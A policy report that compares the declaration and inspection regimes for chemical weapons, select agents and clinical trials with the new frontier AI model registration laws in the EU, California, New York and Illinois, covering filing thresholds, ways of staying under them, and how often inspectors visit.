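# Declaration Regimes for Chemicals, Pathogens and Clinical Trials as Precedents for AI Model Registries

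## Declaration regimes and AI model registration

A declaration regime requires people, firms or states to report their own regulated materials, sites or activities to an authority. Income tax and customs work this way. Governments also run declaration regimes for chemicals with military uses, dangerous pathogens and clinical trials, and since 2023 a few have tried something similar for the most powerful artificial intelligence models. An AI model registry is a government record of AI models or their developers that officials compile from developers' filings.

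Declaration regimes ask holders to report what they have because a laboratory knows what is in its freezer and the government does not, and a form takes much less work than a search. But the people with the most to hide also have the strongest reason not to file, so any such regime needs some way to deal with them.

Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until an official approves it, so people who want to do it have a reason to apply. A declaration alone only puts the filer on record and may lead to an inspection. Declaration systems are therefore cheaper to run and probably easier to get through a legislature, but they lack the main incentive for reluctant parties to come forward. An intermediate kind of law forbids an activity to anyone who has not filed but gives the authority no power to reject a filing, which is roughly what New York has done for AI.

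### Correctness and completeness

An authority that receives declarations has to establish both their correctness (whether what the filers declared is true) and their completeness (whether the filers declared everything they should have). The terms come from nuclear inspection, where the difference turned out to matter a great deal.

If a chemical plant reports 40 tonnes of a substance but holds 60, its declaration is incorrect, and an inspector can discover this by weighing the drums. If the company also owns a second plant that it has never declared, every line on the form may be true, and an inspector who relies on the form would have no reason to look for the second plant. The extreme case is a non-filer, someone who has a duty to declare and has not done so, because there is no form to inspect. Some non-filers are hiding something, while others have never learned that the duty applies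 to them.

Inspectors can finish checking whether the entries in a declaration are correct, but not whether the declaration is complete, since a search that finds nothing shows only that there was nothing in the places searched. The standard example is Iran's nuclear programme, whose history *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts. In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed work that the government had kept secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sent inspectors, who found Iran in breach of its obligations. They could have carefully checked every line of Iran's earlier declarations without learning of the sites that those declarations left out.

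### Three regimes and the events behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and has been in force since 1997. Wasil and colleagues count 193 member states. Each one declares any chemical weapons it has, the plants that once made them, and the civilian factories that work with scheduled chemicals, meaning those on one of the treaty's three lists. The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which also sends the inspectors. Firms report to an office of their own government, which reports to the OPCW, so a gap in a national declaration can mean that the government was dishonest or just that it never found all the country's factories.

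Iraq's use of mustard gas and nerve agents, against Iranian troops in the 1980s and then against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, gave urgency to the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of gas in war, but it did not prohibit states from making or keeping chemical weapons, or require them to declare anything.

The US Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers and inspects holders of select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Its history starts in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to researchers. He used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when he called to complain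 about slow delivery. Possessing plague bacteria was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers, and the resulting rule required a laboratory to register before it shipped or received a select agent. The rule covered orders like the one Harris had placed, but a laboratory that already had plague and kept it in storage did not have to report it, because the rule applied only to transfers.

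Congress closed that gap after someone mailed anthrax to newsrooms and Senate offices in the autumn of 2001. The letters killed five people, made 17 others ill and cost more than $5 billion, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the duty to possession. Congress wanted tighter security, prompt reports from everyone who held a select agent, and a national database of who held which agents and where.

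The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) is closer to a licence than to a declaration. A laboratory cannot start work until the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service certifies it. Under the rules in force in 2005, each certification lasted three years. The FBI fingerprints each person who needs access and searches criminal, immigration, mental health and military records, among others. Anyone under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison is barred, as is anyone with a dishonourable discharge, and the FBI has little discretion.

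Early compliance was poor, even though permission depended on it. Applications for the FBI check were due on 11 April 2003, but the Inspector General found that only 11 per cent had arrived by then, and 3,948 applications had missing or unusable data. Most applicants had legitimate jobs and stood to lose access to their own research, so people would probably comply even less at first with a requirement only to file.

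Clinical trial registration is the civilian precedent. The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, in 2000 under a 1997 law. The law covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases and set no penalty of its own for sponsors who did not comply. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents but published only one, and that the unpublished results gave little support for its use in these patients and raised concern about suicidal thinking. The company denied wrongdoing and settled that August.

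A doctor could read and criticise the published paroxetine trial but had little chance of learning that the unpublished ones existed. This was a completeness problem, and registering trials at the start is a fairly direct remedy, because the entry is made before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome. Leading medical journals began to require registration within months. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires the sponsor or lead investigator of an "applicable clinical trial" (the statute's term for a trial within its scope) to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov and later report the results there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces both requirements.

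Both American regimes began with a narrow duty and broadened it after a public failure. AI filing laws still impose narrow duties and have no long record of compliance to judge them by.

### Who must file about AI models

The United States currently has no federal requirement to declare AI models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed developers to report to the Commerce Department on models above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois has adopted the same threshold, which California and New York also use.

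Of the current duties, only the European Union's applies to individual models. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", for which training compute is again the usual trigger, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. The Commission may also designate a qualifying model that no one has notified, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

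California followed with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the CalMatters bill digest. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them for omissions.

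*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the California approach as companies disclosing information and government bodies verifying their claims. Such verification checks whether the claims are correct. SB 53 has no enrolment step, so the Office of Emergency Services has no list of developers that would help it notice when one has stopped reporting.

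New York and Illinois have added a register of developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. The responsible authority is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which The Paypers calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review.

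The registration duty is in section 1428 of the Act, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the section has no step at which the office approves or refuses anything. A developer meets the requirement by filing truthfully and paying its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

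In the disclosure statement, the developer gives its business names, addresses, principal owners (anyone with 5 per cent or more, if the company is private) and three contacts. The section does not list the names of models, their training compute or any test results, although it allows the office to require further information. DIGIT will publish a list of those who have filed, without the contacts. New York will therefore have a register of developers rather than models. A company could file in January and train a model in March without telling anyone, and its disclosure statement would still be accurate.

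Other parts of the Act deal more directly with the models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, an incident report within 72 hours, and, from large developers, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. For a model used only internally, the quarterly summary is the main routine filing, and it depends on the developer's own assessment.

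Illinois takes the same approach through a different office. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the enacted version, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security from that date, and delays the safety frameworks and annual audits until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes both registration and audits, and calls the audit mandate the first in the country. An outside auditor can check whether a developer's published account is true, but a developer will hire one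 only if it accepts that the law covers it.

| Law | Who receives the filings | Applies from | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | None now |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 2 August 2025 | Models with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 (portal open since 10 November 2026) | Large developers |
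| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 1 January 2027 | Large developers |

### The older regimes as models for AI

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that national governments keep a central database of frontier models, and they justify it largely by precedents from other industries. Their examples include the FDA's registries (such as the one for clinical trials), the Select Agent Program, the EU's chemicals register and the American register of products that contain nuclear material. They argue that governments know who handles plague and who makes pacemakers but know very little about who is building the most capable AI systems.

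The proposed registry would let officials track what frontier models can do and what risks they carry, and identify which models a given rule applies to. Legislators could use the entries to write later rules, and public servants would gain some technical competence from running the registry. Registration would also give the state a named party to take to court, as company registration already does. Developers would report a model's size, training compute, training data, general architecture, security measures and test results, and would review the entry twice a year. New York's disclosure statement requires much less information about the models.

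To keep the burden on developers low, McKernon and colleagues rule out licensing and mandatory standards. The choice is reasonable given that aim, but it makes FSAP a weaker precedent. The FSAP inspections and background checks they mention are part of a system in which the government can refuse approval. Without that power, it is unclear how much control FSAP would still have over laboratories.

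The proposal requires a developer to register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model kept for internal use does not have to be registered. The 1996 transfer rule for pathogens had a similar gap because it applied only when material changed hands. The anthrax letters prompted Congress to cover possession as well. New York's wording is better on this point because it applies to any sufficiently large developer of a frontier model, whether or not the developer releases it.

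The chemical weapons treaty serves instead as a precedent for agreements between states. Wasil and colleagues compare the OPCW, which implements the treaty, with four other international arrangements and conclude that inspection and monitoring powers are essential. They mainly contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and relies on states to volunteer information. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite that convention, and defectors revealed it. However, five cases are a small sample, and by their account Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections while it was an OPCW member. Inspection powers may well be necessary, but a government determined to cheat can still do so despite them.

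## What triggers the duty to declare

Whether a set of declarations is complete depends first on who had to file. A factory below the threshold can legally hold something dangerous without declaring it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the duty to declare depends on the substance and its annual quantity. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) uses a list of organisms and toxins, and American clinical trial law uses the characteristics of the study. The AI laws use training compute, and those in the American states add a revenue test.

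### Chemicals

Schedule 1 contains the warfare agents themselves, such as sarin and mustard gas. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* describes them as chemicals that have been, or could easily be, used as weapons and that have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 is mostly precursors with some industrial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need it as a raw material.

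Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The state must declare the facilities that make these chemicals, and must declare new ones at least 180 days before work starts. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and routine inspection, although 100 grams of a nerve agent is thousands of lethal doses.

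The same annex sets the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals in Part VII, for Schedule 3 chemicals in Part VIII and for unscheduled organic chemicals in Part IX.

| Chemical | Declaration due above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research, medical or pharmaceutical use | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | 1 kg | 10 kg |
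| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, whole site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, single plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The duty to declare Schedule 2 chemicals depends on how much a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to produce, process or consume in the next one. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts. The Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025).

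An ink factory that uses 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year does not have to be declared, because the chemical is in part B of Schedule 2, where the threshold is one tonne. If the factory uses 1.1 tonnes, its government must declare the site's name, owner and address, what each plant there does, how much thiodiglycol it used and for what purpose. That single year keeps the site in the declarations for three years, even if consumption drops back to 900 kilograms. But OPCW inspectors have no routine right to visit until a plant passes 10 tonnes, so between one tonne and 10 the OPCW has to take the declared figures largely on trust.

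The Chemical Weapons Convention generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a scheduled chemical. India's National Authority for the convention gives its industry thresholds of 1 per cent for part A of Schedule 2 and 30 per cent for part B.

The rule for unlisted organic chemicals is a catch-all. A pesticide plant has much of the equipment and skill that a weapons maker would need, whatever it currently makes, so the treaty requires states to list such plants based on size. For each site, states provide only the name, owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and an output range such as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes". Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Even so, this category accounts for most declarations. In 2023, it included 602 of the 680 sites India declared.

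The Indian figures also show how long it can take to find every site that must declare. The catch-all category had 360 sites in 2007 and 509 in 2009, a rise of 41 per cent. New factories seem unlikely to explain all of the increase, and some of it probably came from existing plants whose owners had not realised that a weapons treaty applied to them.

### Pathogens and toxins

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has 63 entries, counting each named virus in a group separately. It includes Ebola, plague, anthrax and ricin, as well as diseases of livestock and crops, such as foot-and-mouth and a bacterial blight of rice. Fifteen entries are Tier 1, the label for agents that would do the most damage if deliberately released. Holders of Tier 1 agents face stricter security rules and must assess the suitability of staff before giving them access.

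There is no minimum quantity for living agents. One vial of plague bacteria triggers the duty to register, which makes sense because the holder can grow more. Toxins do not reproduce, so small amounts are exempt. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* sets the limit at 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams for ricin and 10,000 milligrams for T-2, a fungal toxin. Genetic material has no exempt amount if it encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin and a cell could express it.

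The exempt amounts apply to each principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project), not to the institution. Three professors at one university could each keep 900 milligrams of ricin, 2,700 in all, and the university would not have to register. But if a professor with 600 milligrams gives it all to a colleague who also has 600, the colleague now holds 1,200, and both the colleague and the university are in violation. An administrator who tracked only the university's total would miss the breach, because the transfer doesn't change the total.

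### Clinical trials

The trial law uses a set of conditions instead of a list. A 2016 regulation of the Department of Health and Human Services drew them from the 2007 statute's definition of an applicable clinical trial, and a trial that started on or after 18 January 2017 must meet all of them to qualify. It must be interventional, meaning that the researchers assign people to a treatment instead of only observing them. It must study at least one drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates. It must have a connection to the United States through a trial site there, an FDA authorisation to test the product on people, or a product made there and exported for the study. It must not be a phase 1 drug trial or a small feasibility study of a device.

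Suppose a hospital in Ohio gives an approved antidepressant to 60 migraine patients to see whether it treats migraine. That is an applicable clinical trial, even though the drug has been on sale for years and no company is involved. If the hospital tested talking therapy instead, the law would not cover the trial, because the FDA does not regulate it. The law would also not cover the antidepressant trial if it ran entirely in Germany, with tablets made there and no FDA authorisation.

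Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a new drug in people, usually on a few dozen volunteers, and mainly test safety and dosage. Drug companies regard this work as commercially sensitive, which is probably a large part of why Congress left it out of the registration requirement. A company can therefore test a compound, see it harm volunteers and drop it without any public entry. Sponsors have some room to choose which phase they call a trial, but the regulation limits this by treating a combined phase 1 and 2 trial as phase 2, which must be registered.

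Registration is due within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment, which for most conditions is well before anyone could know the outcome.

### Gaps in the triggers

The best-known failure of a list involves the Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the late Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, exposed it in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir. The agents were still not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter.

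The attack was illegal regardless of the schedules. The CWC bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and a state with a stockpile of Novichok weapons already had a duty to declare it. The schedules determine whether a laboratory that makes a chemical for supposedly peaceful or protective purposes has to declare the work and accept inspectors. The only rule that applied to an unlisted Novichok agent was the catch-all. Because these compounds contain phosphorus and fluorine, a plant would have had to declare production only above 30 tonnes, a threshold far too high for a poison that kills in milligram doses.

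It took 27 months after the poisoning to correct Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had submitted a joint proposal by December 2018, and Russia had submitted its own proposals by the end of January 2019. The member states approved additions to the schedule on 27 November 2019, and these took effect on 7 June 2020.

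A state that had an undeclared facility already working on the new Schedule 1 chemicals, and that meant to continue, had until 2 October 2020 to declare it. The annual report on 2020 had to cover only activity from 7 June onwards. The OPCW had to infer some of these deadlines because the treaty sets none for chemicals that are added to the list while someone is already making them.

American officials can move faster, at least in principle. The statute behind FSAP requires a review of the agent list every two years (Federal Register, 2024). However, the changes that took effect on 16 January 2025 followed formal proposals in 2020 and 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and doubled the exempt amount for conotoxins. In an emergency, the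 agencies can skip most of these steps. In November 2021, the health department added laboratory-made hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses through an interim rule that took effect immediately.

Any list of this kind also leaves out many dangerous agents. HIV and the malaria parasite are not select agents, though officials identified both at an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California.

The definition of a clinical trial needs much less updating than a list of products would, because it refers to whatever the FDA regulates. A drug invented after 2007 is covered as soon as someone tests it in an American hospital. But such a definition requires interpretation, and the government took nine years to issue the detailed regulation.

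People can also stay under a quantity threshold by dividing what they have. For unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the annex applies the 30-tonne threshold to each plant. If a site has two plants that each make 25 tonnes, neither reaches that threshold, and their combined 50 tonnes is far below the 200-tonne threshold for the whole site. A company might divide its production this way for ordinary reasons and never know that it had avoided a declaration.

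To address this problem, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) requires anyone who transfers an exempt amount of toxin to first take reasonable steps to establish that the recipient is eligible and has a legitimate need, and to report anything suspicious. FSAP gives the example of a supplier with three vials that are each below the limit but together above it. Sending all three on the same day, whether in one package or three, counts as a single regulated transfer, which can go only to a registered recipient. If the supplier sends one vial and the recipient says a week later that it is finished, the supplier may send another, provided it believes the explanation. The rule therefore stops buyers from simply splitting an order into several packages, but a buyer who waits between orders and gives a plausible explanation, or who uses several suppliers, could probably get around it.

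Other holders do not know that the law applies to them. The regulated toxins include derivatives such as HT-2, which is not named on the list but has toxic properties similar to those of T-2. Some strains of listed viruses are exempt, including one of the two main branches of monkeypox, but only if the holder can verify which strain they have. In clinical research, the Ohio doctors studying an antidepressant may think that registration is only for drug companies. Inspectors can do little about such people until something draws attention to them, and harsher fines would not help much, since fines deter only those who know about the duty.

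### Compute and revenue thresholds for AI

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The states' heavier duties, including registration in New York and Illinois, apply only if the frontier developer is also "large", meaning that it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

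Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The usual approximation for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

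Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly five times the EU threshold and a little under half of New York's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission about the model, but the model would not make it a frontier developer in New York, however large its revenue. To cross the New York threshold, a model of the same size would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

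The approximation covers the main training run but not the reinforcement learning that follows, on which developers now spend heavily and which California's definition counts towards the total. For a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation should count only the parameters in use. Either correction can be large enough to move a model across a threshold.

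Thresholds also let developers avoid declaring by splitting their activity into parts that each fall below the limit. California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning together with the original training run, and its affiliate rule stops a company from dividing its revenue among subsidiaries. But the state's definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain a good deal of ability from computation that does not obviously count towards its total.

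Ignorance of the law should be a smaller problem for AI registries than for pathogens or trials. Few companies spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run, and those that do have lawyers. A company is more likely to leave a model undeclared because it is close to the threshold and chooses the lower of two defensible estimates.

The larger difficulty is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data. Chemical thresholds do not have this problem, because a kilogram of nerve agent is as lethal now as it was in 1997. The treaty's quantities could therefore stay the same for decades without becoming less strict.

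If the compute required for a given level of capability fell threefold each year, it would fall ninefold in two years. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, just enough to reach the American threshold, would then take about 1.1 × 10^25, only slightly above the EU threshold. After about 17 months, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model in the example while staying below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the American threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years and keep lowering it.

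Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year and 8 over two years. The range was wide, from halving every 14 months (a factor of 3.3 over two years) to halving every 5 months (a factor of 28). The data ended in 2023, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and produced a higher estimate, though one broadly consistent with the earlier work. Threefold therefore looks more likely to be too low than too high.

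Two published models illustrate why training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold of 10^25. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other openly available models, including Llama. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek chose the tests it reported and also trained V3 partly on outputs from another of its own models, but a more than tenfold difference in compute leaves room for a lot of error.

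Developers also keep using more compute, which has the opposite effect of bringing more models above a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The threshold is becoming too low for a registry meant to watch only the few most advanced models, and too high for one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. A legislature can hardly correct for both problems with one number, so it would have to decide what the registry is for.

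The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. Neither route is obviously quicker than those for chemicals and pathogens. If revising a threshold took as long as the OPCW's members took to list the new agents after Salisbury, and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, that compute would fall by a factor of about 12 in the meantime.

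The revenue test does not drift in this way, but it is a less direct measure of danger, because revenue is a poor indicator of what a laboratory has trained. Investors can fund a very large training run at a company that has sold nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and it would not have to register in New York. A company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The test does spare small firms the paperwork, which was presumably the intention.

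## Inspecting what has been declared

The OPCW and the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) send inspectors to compare what a site has declared with what is there. ClinicalTrials.gov staff read the entries but make no site visits. Some AI laws provide for outside checks on developers, but none provides for routine visits by government inspectors.

### A routine inspection of a chemical plant

Suppose an ink factory uses about 13 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. This is above the 10-tonne inspection threshold for the chemical, so the OPCW can inspect the factory without alleging a violation. An algorithm chooses the sites. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, says the choice depends on the risk suggested by a site's declaration and on when it was last inspected.

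The ink factory gets at least 48 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Sites with Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals get 120 hours, and a Schedule 1 facility gets 24 hours before the team lands in the country. The government cannot refuse the inspection. A site could move drums away or clean out a vessel in five days, but it would be much harder to make years of invoices, batch logs and stock counts agree with a false total.

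An inspection team usually has two to four members. National officials check the team's equipment and mandate at the airport and take the inspectors to the site within 12 hours. The company then briefs them for up to three hours. The inspectors need this briefing because declarations contain little information about a site's manufacturing processes.

Next the inspectors walk round the site. They ask to see the plants that handle declared chemicals, as well as disused plants, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and the first-aid room, presumably because a stock of nerve agent antidote would be hard to explain at an ordinary factory. The company may cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets, or let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet from many. The UK National Authority warns companies that doing this routinely will look suspicious.

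Much of the checking is done with records. For a Schedule 2 site, inspectors go through the previous three calendar years and construct a mass balance:

opening stock + purchases = consumption + sales + waste + closing stock.

Suppose the factory started the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 14 more and had 3 left at the end. Its records should then account for 13 tonnes. The batch logs show 12.6 tonnes used in ink and the waste records show another 0.3, so 0.1 tonne is missing. Spills and inaccurate gauges could easily produce a gap of that size, so a careful thief could steal that much without being noticed.

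Inspectors have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site but only 24 at a site with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, where they check only the previous and current years. For unlisted chemicals, they verify total output without attempting a material balance.

Inspectors can also ask for chemical samples to check for scheduled chemicals that should not be there. Company staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. Sampling is rare. The OPCW (2025) reports that six of 200 industry inspections in 2024 included it. There were 11 such inspections in 2015 and none in 2021 or 2022. Most inspections therefore depend on what the inspectors can see and on documents the company itself produced.

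The team drafts its report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the company and its government can suggest corrections. Inspectors record small errors, such as an out-of-date address, as a need to "gather further information", and the company usually corrects them in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a badly wrong quantity or an undeclared plant on the site. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", meaning that missing records or locked doors prevented the inspectors from ruling out secret production of a Schedule 1 chemical or diversion of chemicals to weapons.

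In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections. It recorded no uncertainties and 11 issues requiring further attention, and after 108 of the inspections it asked for more information in future declarations. Three inspections took place at sites that were not open to inspection but appeared to be because of errors in their declarations. Honest companies evidently make many mistakes in their declarations, so a discrepancy is weak evidence of cheating.

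### How often inspectors visit

The average chance of an OPCW inspection in 2024 was the number of sites inspected divided by the number open to inspection.

| Category | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Chance of a visit | Average interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
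| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 32 years |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 25 years |

Inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals. But the 4,441 sites in the catch-all category include plants with the equipment to make weapons, and most of these sites could go decades without an inspection. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, counts 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025. That is fewer than the number of sites now open to inspection, and many were repeat visits.

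A site's chance of inspection also varies by country, because the treaty limits how many inspections each state must accept. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the limit is three a year plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 such sites can receive up to four inspections a year, so each site has at most a 20 per cent chance. India declared 602 sites for unlisted chemicals alone in 2023, so the chance for each was at most about 3 per cent. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 British organisations that declared unlisted organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors visited three such sites that year and took samples at one.

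The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020, when the pandemic began. The number has recovered slowly, and the budget adopted by member states provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027 (OPCW, 2025). If the number of sites stays the same, this would raise the average chance of a visit from 3.9 to 4.8 per cent by 2027.

### Laboratories and the people who work in them

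The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has far fewer sites to inspect and visits them much more often. In 2024 it had 230 registered entities, about two-thirds of them universities or state and local government laboratories, and made 196 inspections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) carried out 119 of these on its own, the agriculture department's inspection service carried out 24, and the two agencies carried out 53 together.

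This works out at 0.85 inspections per entity. The share of entities inspected may be lower than 85 per cent, because inspectors may go to the same laboratory more than once in a year. If they had chosen an entity at random for each of the 196 visits, about 57 per cent of entities would have had at least one. The true share is probably between 57 and 85 per cent, since FSAP plans its visits around the renewal of each registration.

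The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it sent 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking 19 days on average. It sent 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days, and a 43-day lapse in federal funding delayed all but one of the 20 late reports. Some of the reports may cover inspections from late 2024, so the number of inspections in 2025 could be somewhat different. Two inspections, possibly at the same laboratory, led to an "immediate action" observation, which the program must send within 10 business days.

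FSAP inspectors check that the registration is accurate, examine locks, ventilation, training records and waste handling, and compare the contents of freezers with the inventory. But they cannot do a mass balance on a living organism, because it can multiply. A technician could grow a flask of plague bacteria from one vial and take some home, and the freezer would still match the inventory. Inventories are also prone to ordinary error. Laboratories reported nine losses of select agents in 2024. Eight turned out to be mistakes in the records, and in the ninth case the laboratory found the missing material.

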